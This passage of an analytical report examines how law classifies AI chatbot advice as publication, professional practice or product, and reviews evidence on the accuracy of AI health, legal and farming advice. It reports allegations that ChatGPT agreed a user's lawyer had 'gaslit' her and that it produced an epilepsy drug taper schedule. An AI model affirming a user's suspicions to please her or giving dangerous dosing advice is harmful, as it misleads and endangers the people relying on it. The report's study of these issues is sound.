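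The classification affects what an injured person can recover. In the United States, publishers owe readers very limited legal duties, while the maker of a defective product may have to pay damages even if it was careful. In some places, proof of unlicensed practice helps the injured person win a negligence claim. Courts and legislatures drew these lines for books, charts and form-filling programs, and chatbots share some features with each.

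### Books, charts and a village manual

The best-known guide for people with no professional to ask is *Where There Is No Doctor*. David Werner, a biologist by training who worked with villagers in the mountains of western Mexico, published it in Spanish in the early 1970s and in English in 1977. It has since been translated into more than 80 languages. The book explains how to recognise pneumonia, gives doses of common medicines, and describes the signs that mean a patient needs more skilled help. Anyone can use it, whereas Alaska's health aides need a certificate and a supervisor to treat patients from their manual.

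The book contains much of what a doctor would say, but publishing it is not practising medicine, because Werner wrote for everyone and never advised a particular patient. New York's highest court made the same distinction for legal advice in 1967. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, had written *How to Avoid Probate!*, a bestseller of forms and instructions, and a lawyers' association tried to stop him selling it in the state. The court ruled for Dacey, adopting the reasoning of a lower-court dissent that found no relationship of trust between an author and an individual reader.

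Readers harmed by what they read have little recourse. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check that its books are accurate, because fear of being sued could discourage people from publishing useful information.

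The mushroom hunters in *Winter* relied on earlier cases about aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), a chart for the Las Vegas airport showed two views of the approach at the same size, although the scale of one was five times that of the other. The Ninth Circuit agreed that this made the chart defective. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the court upheld a verdict against the same chart maker after a cargo plane crashed near Cold Bay, Alaska, even though the error was in a government landing procedure that the company had reproduced. The *Winter* court distinguished these cases by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use one. It added that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

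The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about print in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column recommended applying grated horseradish for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the mistake was in the advice and not in the printed paper.

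A chatbot that repeats a general paragraph about fever looks much like Werner's book. One that asks for the child's weight and the strength of the syrup, then calculates how many millilitres to give, is closer to the chart, because the parent uses the number directly. Unlike Putnam, which distributed someone else's text, the developer has no outside author behind the chatbot's answer, and *Winter* did not decide whether authors are liable. Section 230 of the Communications Act also protects American websites from claims over what other people post. It probably does not cover text that a company's own model generates, but no appeals court appears to have ruled on this.

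### When does a program practise law?

In the 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms. It asked users questions, suggested which documents they needed, and adapted the forms to their answers. The Texas committee that polices the unauthorised practice of law sued. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that the program, despite its disclaimers, went beyond a book of sample forms and amounted to unauthorised practice, and he banned its sale in the state.

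The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. Its 1999 statute provides that the practice of law does not include selling or distributing books, forms or computer software, as long as the product clearly states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The federal appeals court then lifted the ban. The wording seems broad enough to cover a modern chatbot, although legislators had in mind programs whose text was all written in advance by people.

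Other courts looked at how much the program decided for the user. The bankrupt man in *In re Reynoso* (2007) had paid to use a website that took his details and produced his court papers. The software chose which of his possessions to list as protected from creditors and which law protected them. The Ninth Circuit held that the business behind the site had practised law without a licence. The judges treated the program's choices as the business's own, rejecting the owner's argument that he only sold software.

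Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more permissive view in September 2021, when it ruled that a contract generator did not provide a legal service. The publisher Wolters Kluwer ran Smartlaw, a website that assembled contracts from customers' answers to a questionnaire. The Hamburg bar argued that this was a legal service, which German law reserves for authorised people. The statute requires a legal service to concern another person's specific affairs and to need a legal examination of the individual case. The court found that Smartlaw met neither condition, because its programmers had written the clauses in advance for typical situations and customers did not expect anyone to examine their case.

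That reasoning covers the German equivalent of Quicken Family Lawyer, but it is harder to apply when a tenant uploads an eviction notice and asks a chatbot whether it is valid. The chatbot's answer depends on that notice, and the tenant expects it to examine the case. A court could still hold that the developer did not act in the tenant's affairs, because it trained the model without knowing the tenant existed. In England this question rarely arises, because the law lets anyone give most kinds of legal advice.

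### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

AI companies can also make the more basic argument that a program cannot practise a profession because it is not a person. An American appeals court came close to endorsing this in *Lola v. Skadden* (2015), a dispute about overtime pay for a lawyer who sorted documents. The court reasoned that someone who does only work that could be done entirely by a machine is not practising law. Read broadly, that would mean that work stops being professional practice as soon as software can do it, but the court relied partly on what the two sides had agreed about routine document review.

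Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) is testing the argument in federal court in Chicago. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and given up the right to pursue it. When she wanted to reopen the case a year later, her lawyer told her she could not. According to the allegations described in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT replied that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write the motion to reopen.

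The court refused that motion in February 2025, according to the National Law Review, but the filings continued. Nippon counts more than 60 of them across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation. It spent about $300,000 responding, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. Nippon is suing OpenAI for unauthorised practice of law, interference with the settlement, and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process.

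OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon's case in May 2026. In a filing that RTÉ quoted, it argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and does not possess or apply legal expertise. It also described ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. Kalish finds the two positions hard to reconcile. Nippon answers that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool, much as the judges in *Reynoso* held the website's owner responsible.

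Nippon's choice of statute may weaken its claim. Illinois's Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law, and a 1917 act bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit, but Nippon sued under the older one. If the judge rejects the claim because the older act does not fit, the ruling will leave open whether a company can break the 1917 act through a chatbot. The case was still pending in October 2026, and the judge does not seem to have ruled on OpenAI's motion since.

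Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the dispute is about a product and that unauthorised practice is the wrong question. The claims about the settlement and the abuse of process could survive without the unauthorised practice claim, because they require proof that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else, without requiring a court to hold that an AI can practise law.

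Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, since it was the user's opponent and never took ChatGPT's advice. A ruling in its favour would protect people from large numbers of bad filings, a growing problem. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. But such a ruling would do little for a tenant who lost a good defence because of a chatbot's mistake, and it might lead OpenAI to stop helping with court papers.

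### New York's bill

New York lawmakers have tried to settle the matter by statute. Senator Gonzalez introduced S7263 in April 2025. As introduced, the bill would have barred anyone who ran a chatbot from letting it give a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a human. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that injured users could sue for actual losses and, if the violation was wilful, recover legal fees. The first Assembly version, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), went further and would have banned medical and psychological advice outright.

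A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill with reservations. Its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) objects that the bill treated interior design and land surveying like medicine, and recommends starting with professions where mistakes threaten health, safety or constitutional rights. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill is too vague and that courts would have to guess where information ends and practice begins. Yolin, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, predicts more lawsuits against companies that run chatbots but doubts that the bill would do much to curb unlicensed practice (*New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, 2026).

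Business groups objected most to the bill's rule that a company could not escape liability by telling users they were talking to a machine. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) calls this strict liability for honest conduct and proposes protecting any AI product that identifies itself as AI, claims no licence and tells users to consult a professional. That proposal would protect nearly every large chatbot, even when it recommends a dangerous dose to a parent. The council also wanted lawmakers to limit the bill to chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

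It got the second change. In May 2026 the sponsors rewrote the bill, and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) contains the new text:

- An operator may not knowingly let its chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious practitioner in a way that would be unlawful for a human.
- The covered professions include medicine, nursing, pharmacy, veterinary medicine, psychology and law.
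- Telling users that they are talking to a machine is still no defence.
- An operator is not liable if a user deliberately got round its safeguards to produce the impersonation.
- The attorney general can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Injured users lost their right to sue under the bill, though they could complain to the attorney general and a court could order "other remedies". The earlier definition of who was responsible included government entities, but the new one does not mention them, so a state health department's chatbot may no longer be covered.

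Both versions exclude developers that license their technology to an operator. OpenAI would be responsible for ChatGPT, but if a charity built a fever service on OpenAI's model, the charity would be the operator. Neither would break the amended law if its chatbot recommended a dose without posing as a doctor or nurse. The bill also covers a chatbot that poses as a vet and treats a goat, but not one that poses as an agronomist, since agronomy is not on the list.

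The bill does not appear to have become law. According to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), it went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, a few days after the Assembly version became ready for a vote. In August, Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill that adds teachers (the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). Both bills will lapse at the end of December, when the legislature's two-year term ends, unless they pass first. In October, Governor Hochul signed a separate chatbot law that bans certain features of companion chatbots for users under 18 (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

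### Therapy bots and false credentials

Several states have passed narrower laws, mostly about mental health, that differ in what they forbid. Since August 2025, only licensed professionals may offer therapy in Illinois. They may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help materials and peer support, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a general-purpose chatbot that a lonely person talks to every night.

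Nevada's law of the same year mainly bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, with a penalty of up to $15,000. Dechert groups a Tennessee law with Nevada's. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human and limits what companies may do with users' information. California covers health care more widely. Since January 2026 it has banned AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a health professional's licence, and the boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce the ban.

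A rule against false credentials does very little harm to a remote user, because a parent gains nothing from a chatbot that pretends to be a paediatrician. Illinois's approach is more of a burden where there are no therapists, because it removes a service without replacing it. It may also push people towards general-purpose chatbots, whose makers promise nothing about mental health and may have tested them less for that use.

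Users have also started to allege unlicensed practice in their own lawsuits. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment before a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Proving unlicensed practice can help a plaintiff even if no prosecutor acts. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a licence was not evidence of negligence, but the legislature later changed the rule for medicine. If someone practises medicine in New York without a licence and injures a patient, the unlicensed practice alone now counts as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant has to rebut. A family could try to use this rule against a chatbot company, but it would first have to persuade a court that the company had practised medicine.

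### Chatbots as defective products

American courts have been more receptive to the idea that a chatbot is a product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

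The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested the ruling. It is one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case and does not bind other courts. It also leaves unclear how to classify wrong advice. A missing age check is plainly part of an app's design, but advice to take a wrong dose could be either a design defect, because the company released a model that makes such errors, or an incorrect idea like the one in the mushroom guide.

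A case filed in California in October 2026 raises this question. Bowen Wan had epilepsy and took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, which prevents seizures. Her parents say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the dose to zero and that this contributed to her death. They are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for product liability, among other claims (EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026)). They also say that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the allegations.

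In another California case, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). His claim is probably harder to fit into product law, because reassurance that persuades someone to wait is closer to ordinary conversation than a tapering schedule, whose numbers a patient can follow exactly, as a pilot follows a chart. The pastor would also have to show that he would have gone to a doctor in time without ChatGPT's advice.

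### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has legislated that software can be a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems whether they run on a phone or a remote server. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a business. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under a 1985 directive that did not mention software. A chatbot already on the market by that date could come under the new rules if its developer later modifies it substantially.

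Member states had until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state missed that date, a family there would have to use the older national law until its parliament acted, because a person generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company.

The directive helps injured people who cannot identify the flaw in the software, a problem that defeats many American claims. A claimant who shows a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

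But the directive's introductory text also states that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This preserves much of the *Krone* decision. A developer could argue that its chatbot worked properly and only the information was wrong. The family would reply that the software's function is to produce safe answers, so a dangerous dose shows that the software is defective. The family's argument seems stronger where the software calculates something from the user's details, but the Court of Justice will probably have to decide.

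The directive also limits the types of loss that companies must pay for. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, except property used only for work. A farmhand who breathed in an over-strong spray could therefore claim, but a commercial grower could not claim for a crop scorched by the same spray. The tenant who lost a home because of bad legal advice could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss.

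### The US drug regulator's line

Some software also needs a regulator's permission before anyone can sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software that its maker intends to diagnose or treat disease. Congress exempted some programs in 2016, but only those that support health professionals who can check the reasons for a recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients or their caregivers.

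In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on tools for professionals and on low-risk wellness products, such as apps that encourage exercise. It did not extend the professional exemption to tools for patients, so an app marketed to parents for detecting pneumonia is still a medical device. Whether software is a device depends largely on the maker's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore answer a parent who asks whether a child has pneumonia, without FDA review, if its developer does not market it for diagnosis.

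A company that builds a tool for one illness and tests it on children thus faces more regulation than one that offers a general-purpose chatbot. A practical reason is that the FDA could hardly review every answer such a chatbot might give. But as a result, the parent is more likely to be using the product that no regulator has examined.

FDA review does not compensate injured patients, and it can reduce what they recover. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks most state-law claims about a device's design. Patients generally keep their claims if the device reached the market through the easier route, which requires only that it be similar to an existing one.

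### Where professionals are scarcest

India has one of the few explicit rules on AI that advises patients. Its Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of 2020, which form part of the code of conduct for doctors, do not allow AI-based platforms to counsel patients or prescribe medicines. AI may assist a registered doctor, who must deliver the final advice directly. Regulators can blacklist a telemedicine platform that breaks the guidelines. It is much less clear that the guidelines apply to a general-purpose chatbot, whose company does not claim to offer telemedicine.

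The rule requires a doctor even where none is available. It somewhat resembles India's decision after independence to abolish its lower tier of doctors, which left villages dependent on informal providers. A careful health company may now keep its AI away from patients, while villagers use whatever chatbot is already on their phones. The government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 proposed relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a new AI statute.

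Those existing laws offer an injured Indian user little. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines a product as something in a gaseous, liquid or solid state, and software does not clearly fit that definition. The act also excludes free services. That exclusion probably keeps a family from suing over an ASHA's advice in the consumer courts, and it would also apply to the free version of a chatbot. An injured user could still bring an ordinary negligence suit, and a paying subscriber could also bring a consumer claim.

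South Africa's law is more generous on paper. The Consumer Protection Act of 2008 defines goods to include information, data and software. It makes producers, importers, distributors and retailers liable for injuries from unsafe or defective goods without proof of negligence, and inadequate warnings can also make them liable. A South African court could therefore treat a chatbot's wrong dose as a defect without first deciding whether the advice was software or information, a question the EU directive leaves open. But again, most people do not pay for chatbots, and the act covers goods that a business supplies for consideration, meaning something of value in return. No reported case seems to decide whether a user's data or attention is enough.

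Nigeria's 2018 competition and consumer protection statute makes businesses liable for damage from defective goods or from the supply of a service. This avoids the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. As in South Africa, there seems to be no published ruling that applies the statute to AI advice.

Kenya appears to have no rule that classifies AI advice to the public. Its Digital Health Act of 2023 deals mainly with health data and digital health services, and does not seem to settle whether a chatbot may advise a patient or who pays if the advice is wrong. Kenya published a national AI strategy in March 2025, and Rwanda has had a national AI policy since 2023, but neither gives an injured person a right to claim compensation. In both countries, an injured user would have to rely on general negligence and consumer protection rules that were not written with software in mind.

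Even someone with a good claim may have to sue a company that has no office or assets in the country. Kenyan courts have shown some willingness to hear such cases. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a claim against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, over posts that the claimants link to killings in Ethiopia. A Kenyan family could cite that ruling against a foreign chatbot company, but might still have to ask an American court to enforce any award.

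### What the injured user can recover, and whether disclaimers work

Product liability is probably the best claim for the parent of a child who received a dangerous dose, because the injury is physical and the family does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The tenant needs to claim under the law on professional practice or ordinary negligence, because product law rarely compensates someone who has lost only money. A farmer in the United States could bring a product claim for a scorched crop, but generally not for a poor harvest. If a court treats the advice as publication, all three are likely to lose.

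| If the law treats the advice as | The user has to show | Main obstacle | Effect of a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Usually a duty that publishers do not owe | *Winter* and similar rulings | Seldom needed |
| Professional practice | That the company practised without a licence, and that this caused the loss | "Software is not a person"; many laws leave enforcement to officials | A defence in Texas for legal software; no defence under New York's bill |
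| Product | A defect that caused injury or damaged property | The argument that wrong information is not a defect | Weak against claims for physical injury |

Disclaimers work best against claims of unauthorised practice of law in Texas, where the 1999 statute requires a clear notice for the exemption to apply. They are much weaker against claims for physical injury. American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use a contract term to avoid liability for injuries, and the EU directive forbids such terms altogether. In the United Kingdom, a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence.

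American negligence claims are less predictable, because many states enforce agreements in which an adult accepts the risk of someone else's carelessness. California, where OpenAI is based, limits such agreements for important public services. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required patients to sign away the right to sue before admission. The state's Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement, because patients needed the care and could not bargain over the terms. A parent with no clinic within a day's journey could argue that a chatbot is in a similar position to the hospital. OpenAI could reply that it is not a hospital and never took the child on as a patient.

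A disclaimer can also count as a warning, which helps make a product safe enough to sell. A specific warning, such as "do not stop this medicine suddenly, because it can cause seizures", might prevent an injury and help the company in court. A developer that knows many of its users live far from a clinic may struggle to argue that a general instruction to consult a professional was adequate.

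## How good is AI advice when no professional checks it?

The case for letting people rely on a chatbot's advice depends on how often the advice is right and whether people can use it, however the law classifies it. A model can do very well on a written medical case and still fail to help a parent, because the parent has to know which symptoms to mention and then act on the reply.

Some studies of AI advice test the model alone on a complete written case, some test members of the public using it, and some test a health worker or other adviser using it. Even when a model did well alone, people using it often did not. Most of the evidence is about health, with much less on law and farming.

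### The model alone on a written case

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. For each case, it had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department at once. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms.

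In clear emergencies, 33 of ChatGPT Health's 64 answers were not urgent enough. The 64 answers came from only four cases, which covered an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency. It did worse when a patient was still fairly stable but likely to deteriorate.

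It also made the opposite mistake, telling patients to see a doctor in 83 of the 128 answers where they could safely have stayed at home. An unnecessary visit is a minor nuisance in a city but expensive for a family a day's journey from a clinic. Adding test results and measurements such as blood pressure raised accuracy on the clear cases from 55% to 78%, but a parent at home rarely has this information.

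The test's format explains some of the missed emergencies, because the chatbot had to answer with a single letter and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. With the original format, 82% of the models' answers fell within the range doctors had accepted, and 17% of answers to emergency cases were not urgent enough.

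When patients' messages sounded more natural and the models replied in their own words, the figure for emergencies rose to 50%. But all of those answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than going to an emergency department. A parent who lives a day's journey from the clinic would need to leave immediately in either case.

Models have done better on questions from community health workers. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 of these workers in Rwanda. Experts graded the answers that five models and Rwandan doctors and nurses gave to about 500 of the questions. Every model scored higher than the doctors and nurses. Google's Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.83 points higher than the doctors on a five-point scale, averaged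 over 11 measures such as accuracy and safety. Scores fell by only 0.15 points when four of the models worked in Kinyarwanda, the national language. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda.

A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's. Checking a model's answers costs far more than producing them. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having experts grade the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its graders.

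The clinicians fell furthest behind on completeness, since they wrote shorter answers. The questions were also unusually thorough. The researchers had trained the workers to describe a case fully, and nurses rejected about a fifth of the submissions, many presumably because they lacked essential details. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports broadly similar results from written cases in Kenya. Neither study shows how good the advice is when a worker leaves out an important symptom, such as a child's vomiting.

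### Members of the public

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots for patients, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

The best test of AI advice that no professional checks is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek. Some participants used either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

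| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. They often gave the chatbot only part of the relevant information. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but mixed it with others, and users did not know which to take seriously. When two people described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, the chatbot told one to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

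The participants were acting out a scenario, and a frightened parent might describe symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did. British adults can also consult good public health websites in their own language, so the control group was better equipped than many villagers are. The trial shows that a model's score on written cases greatly overstates what a user gets from it, but given these limits, it does not prove that a chatbot is useless where there is no other help.

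Few studies have followed real patients to see what they did after getting AI advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that experiments and surveys on using a chatbot to check symptoms mostly recorded what people said they would do.

### Health workers with an AI second opinion

A health worker can examine the patient and ask questions, which ought to solve some of these problems. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025 (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). The study covered 660 patients and 21 community health extension workers, who have a three-year diploma and often run rural clinics without a doctor.

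Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, sent it to a language model for comment and revised it. A doctor then examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The doctor later graded the worker's two plans without being told which was revised. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections to patients with relevant symptoms.

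The workers said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed the prescription for 54% of patients. The doctors found something wrong with 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The revised plans left out slightly fewer necessary medicines but included more useless tests. For anaemia, the AI's comments led workers to add 27 tests, and only one was positive.

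About half of the AI's suggestions would have brought the worker's plan closer to the doctor's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Workers followed roughly one suggestion in three and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. A person between the AI and the patient is therefore a weak safeguard if that person cannot tell good advice from bad.

Three academic doctors reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients and found errors in about 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The doctors who had met the same patients saw no clear improvement. The academics had more training and may have given more weight to long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But they saw only the notes, and an AI's comments can make a plan look more thorough without making it suit the patient better.

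Studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, found a similar difference between results in the records and results for patients. GPT-4o read clinicians' notes during each visit and raised a red alert if it detected a serious problem. The clinicians were clinical officers, who are registered and have three years' training and an internship, so they were better qualified than most lay advisers. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in total. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Patients in that group were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out most of this study.

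In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate leaned towards fewer failures with the tool, but it ranged from 13 fewer per 1,000 patients to one more. The AI group's notes were clearly better. The tool cost about four cents a patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics.

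Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so the AI may have had less to improve than it would in a remote public clinic. The result still provides no evidence of a large benefit to patients.

Less experienced health workers may gain more from AI advice, but they may also question it less. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) asked 36 health workers in Lagos to answer 15 questions from patients, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT. Clinicians rated the answers with ChatGPT higher on every measure, and the 12 community health extension workers improved most. They were also less likely than the doctors to report disagreeing with ChatGPT. Practice may explain part of the gain, because everyone answered without ChatGPT first. Most of the researchers worked for mDoc, a company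 that sells AI-supported health coaching.

India's village health volunteers, known as ASHAs, seem to trust AI in a similar way. *ASHABot* (Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs that referred questions to human experts when it could not answer them. The volunteers treated its answers as authoritative and asked it questions they were embarrassed to ask their supervisors. The study relied on interviews and usage logs and did not measure whether patients received better care.

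A trial in Rwanda may eventually provide better evidence on community health workers. The global health organisation PATH announced it in July 2025 as a "silent" trial, in which the AI's advice does not affect patients' care. PATH promised results that September in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025), but none appear to have been published.

### Legal help without a lawyer

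On legal research questions, models can match lawyers. In 2025 the testing company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and several specialist tools on about 200 questions from American law firms. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and a group of lawyers scored 71% (*Vals Legal AI Report*, 2025). Like the written medical cases, these questions already contained the relevant facts. A tenant asking for advice may leave out the date on the landlord's notice because they don't know it matters.

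People are also inclined to believe the answers. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people. Participants who did not know the source of the legal advice were more willing to act on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from lawyers. This finding doesn't show whether the advice was right, but it suggests that people will not treat it with much caution.

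Alaska's court system learned how much checking a legal chatbot needs when it built AVA, which helps people deal with a dead relative's estate. The project was planned for three months but took more than a year, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). In testing, AVA suggested looking for help from the alumni of an Alaska law school, although the state has no law school. Staff cut the test from 91 questions to 16 because people had to check every answer.

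Invented citations are the best-documented harm. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* listed more than 500 court cases involving material fabricated by AI by November 2025, many from people without lawyers. The count is a poor measure of how often chatbots mislead people, because it includes only errors that a judge or opponent noticed and the database doesn't record the total number of AI-assisted filings. Lawyers also find a false citation much more easily than a defence that nobody raised.

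Evidence on advisers who use AI is thin as well. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2024), about 90 American legal aid professionals received access to AI tools, and most said they got more done. The study did not test whether their clients won more often, and no published randomised trial seems to have tested whether people win more often when they use a chatbot on their own. The randomised trials of lawyers in eviction cases measured court outcomes, and a trial of chatbots could do the same.

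### Farm advice and harvests

*Large language models and agricultural extension services* (Tzachor, Devare and colleagues, 2023) described errors in ChatGPT's advice for Nigerian cassava growers. This early warning was still circulating in 2024, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the chatbots available to farmers generally use newer models and look up answers in collections of farming documents.

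*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five such services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, including Digital Green's. If a Kenyan farmer phones to ask when to plant beans, one model turns the Swahili speech into text and another translates it into English. The system fetches a weather forecast and searches its documents, and a language model writes an answer. The system then translates the answer and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after the question. A mistake at any step could change the advice. For example, if the speech model transcribes the size of a sprayer incorrectly, a correct calculation will still produce the wrong dose.

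The survey firm 60 Decibels interviewed more than 800 users. Satisfaction was high, with a net promoter score of 60, compared with 46 for similar digital services worldwide. The score is the share of users who would strongly recommend a service minus the share who would not. But a third of farmers found the information hard to understand, especially those with less schooling. Half of those who did not follow the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. The sample was unusually educated, with 30% reporting a university, polytechnic or other higher degree.

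The survey did not measure yields, and satisfied farmers may have received wrong advice. For example, a farmer who was told to use too weak a pesticide mix may blame the pest rather than the advice. Collis and colleagues report that several of the organisations were preparing studies of yields and incomes, but there seem to be no published results on harvests from a randomised trial of a farming chatbot.

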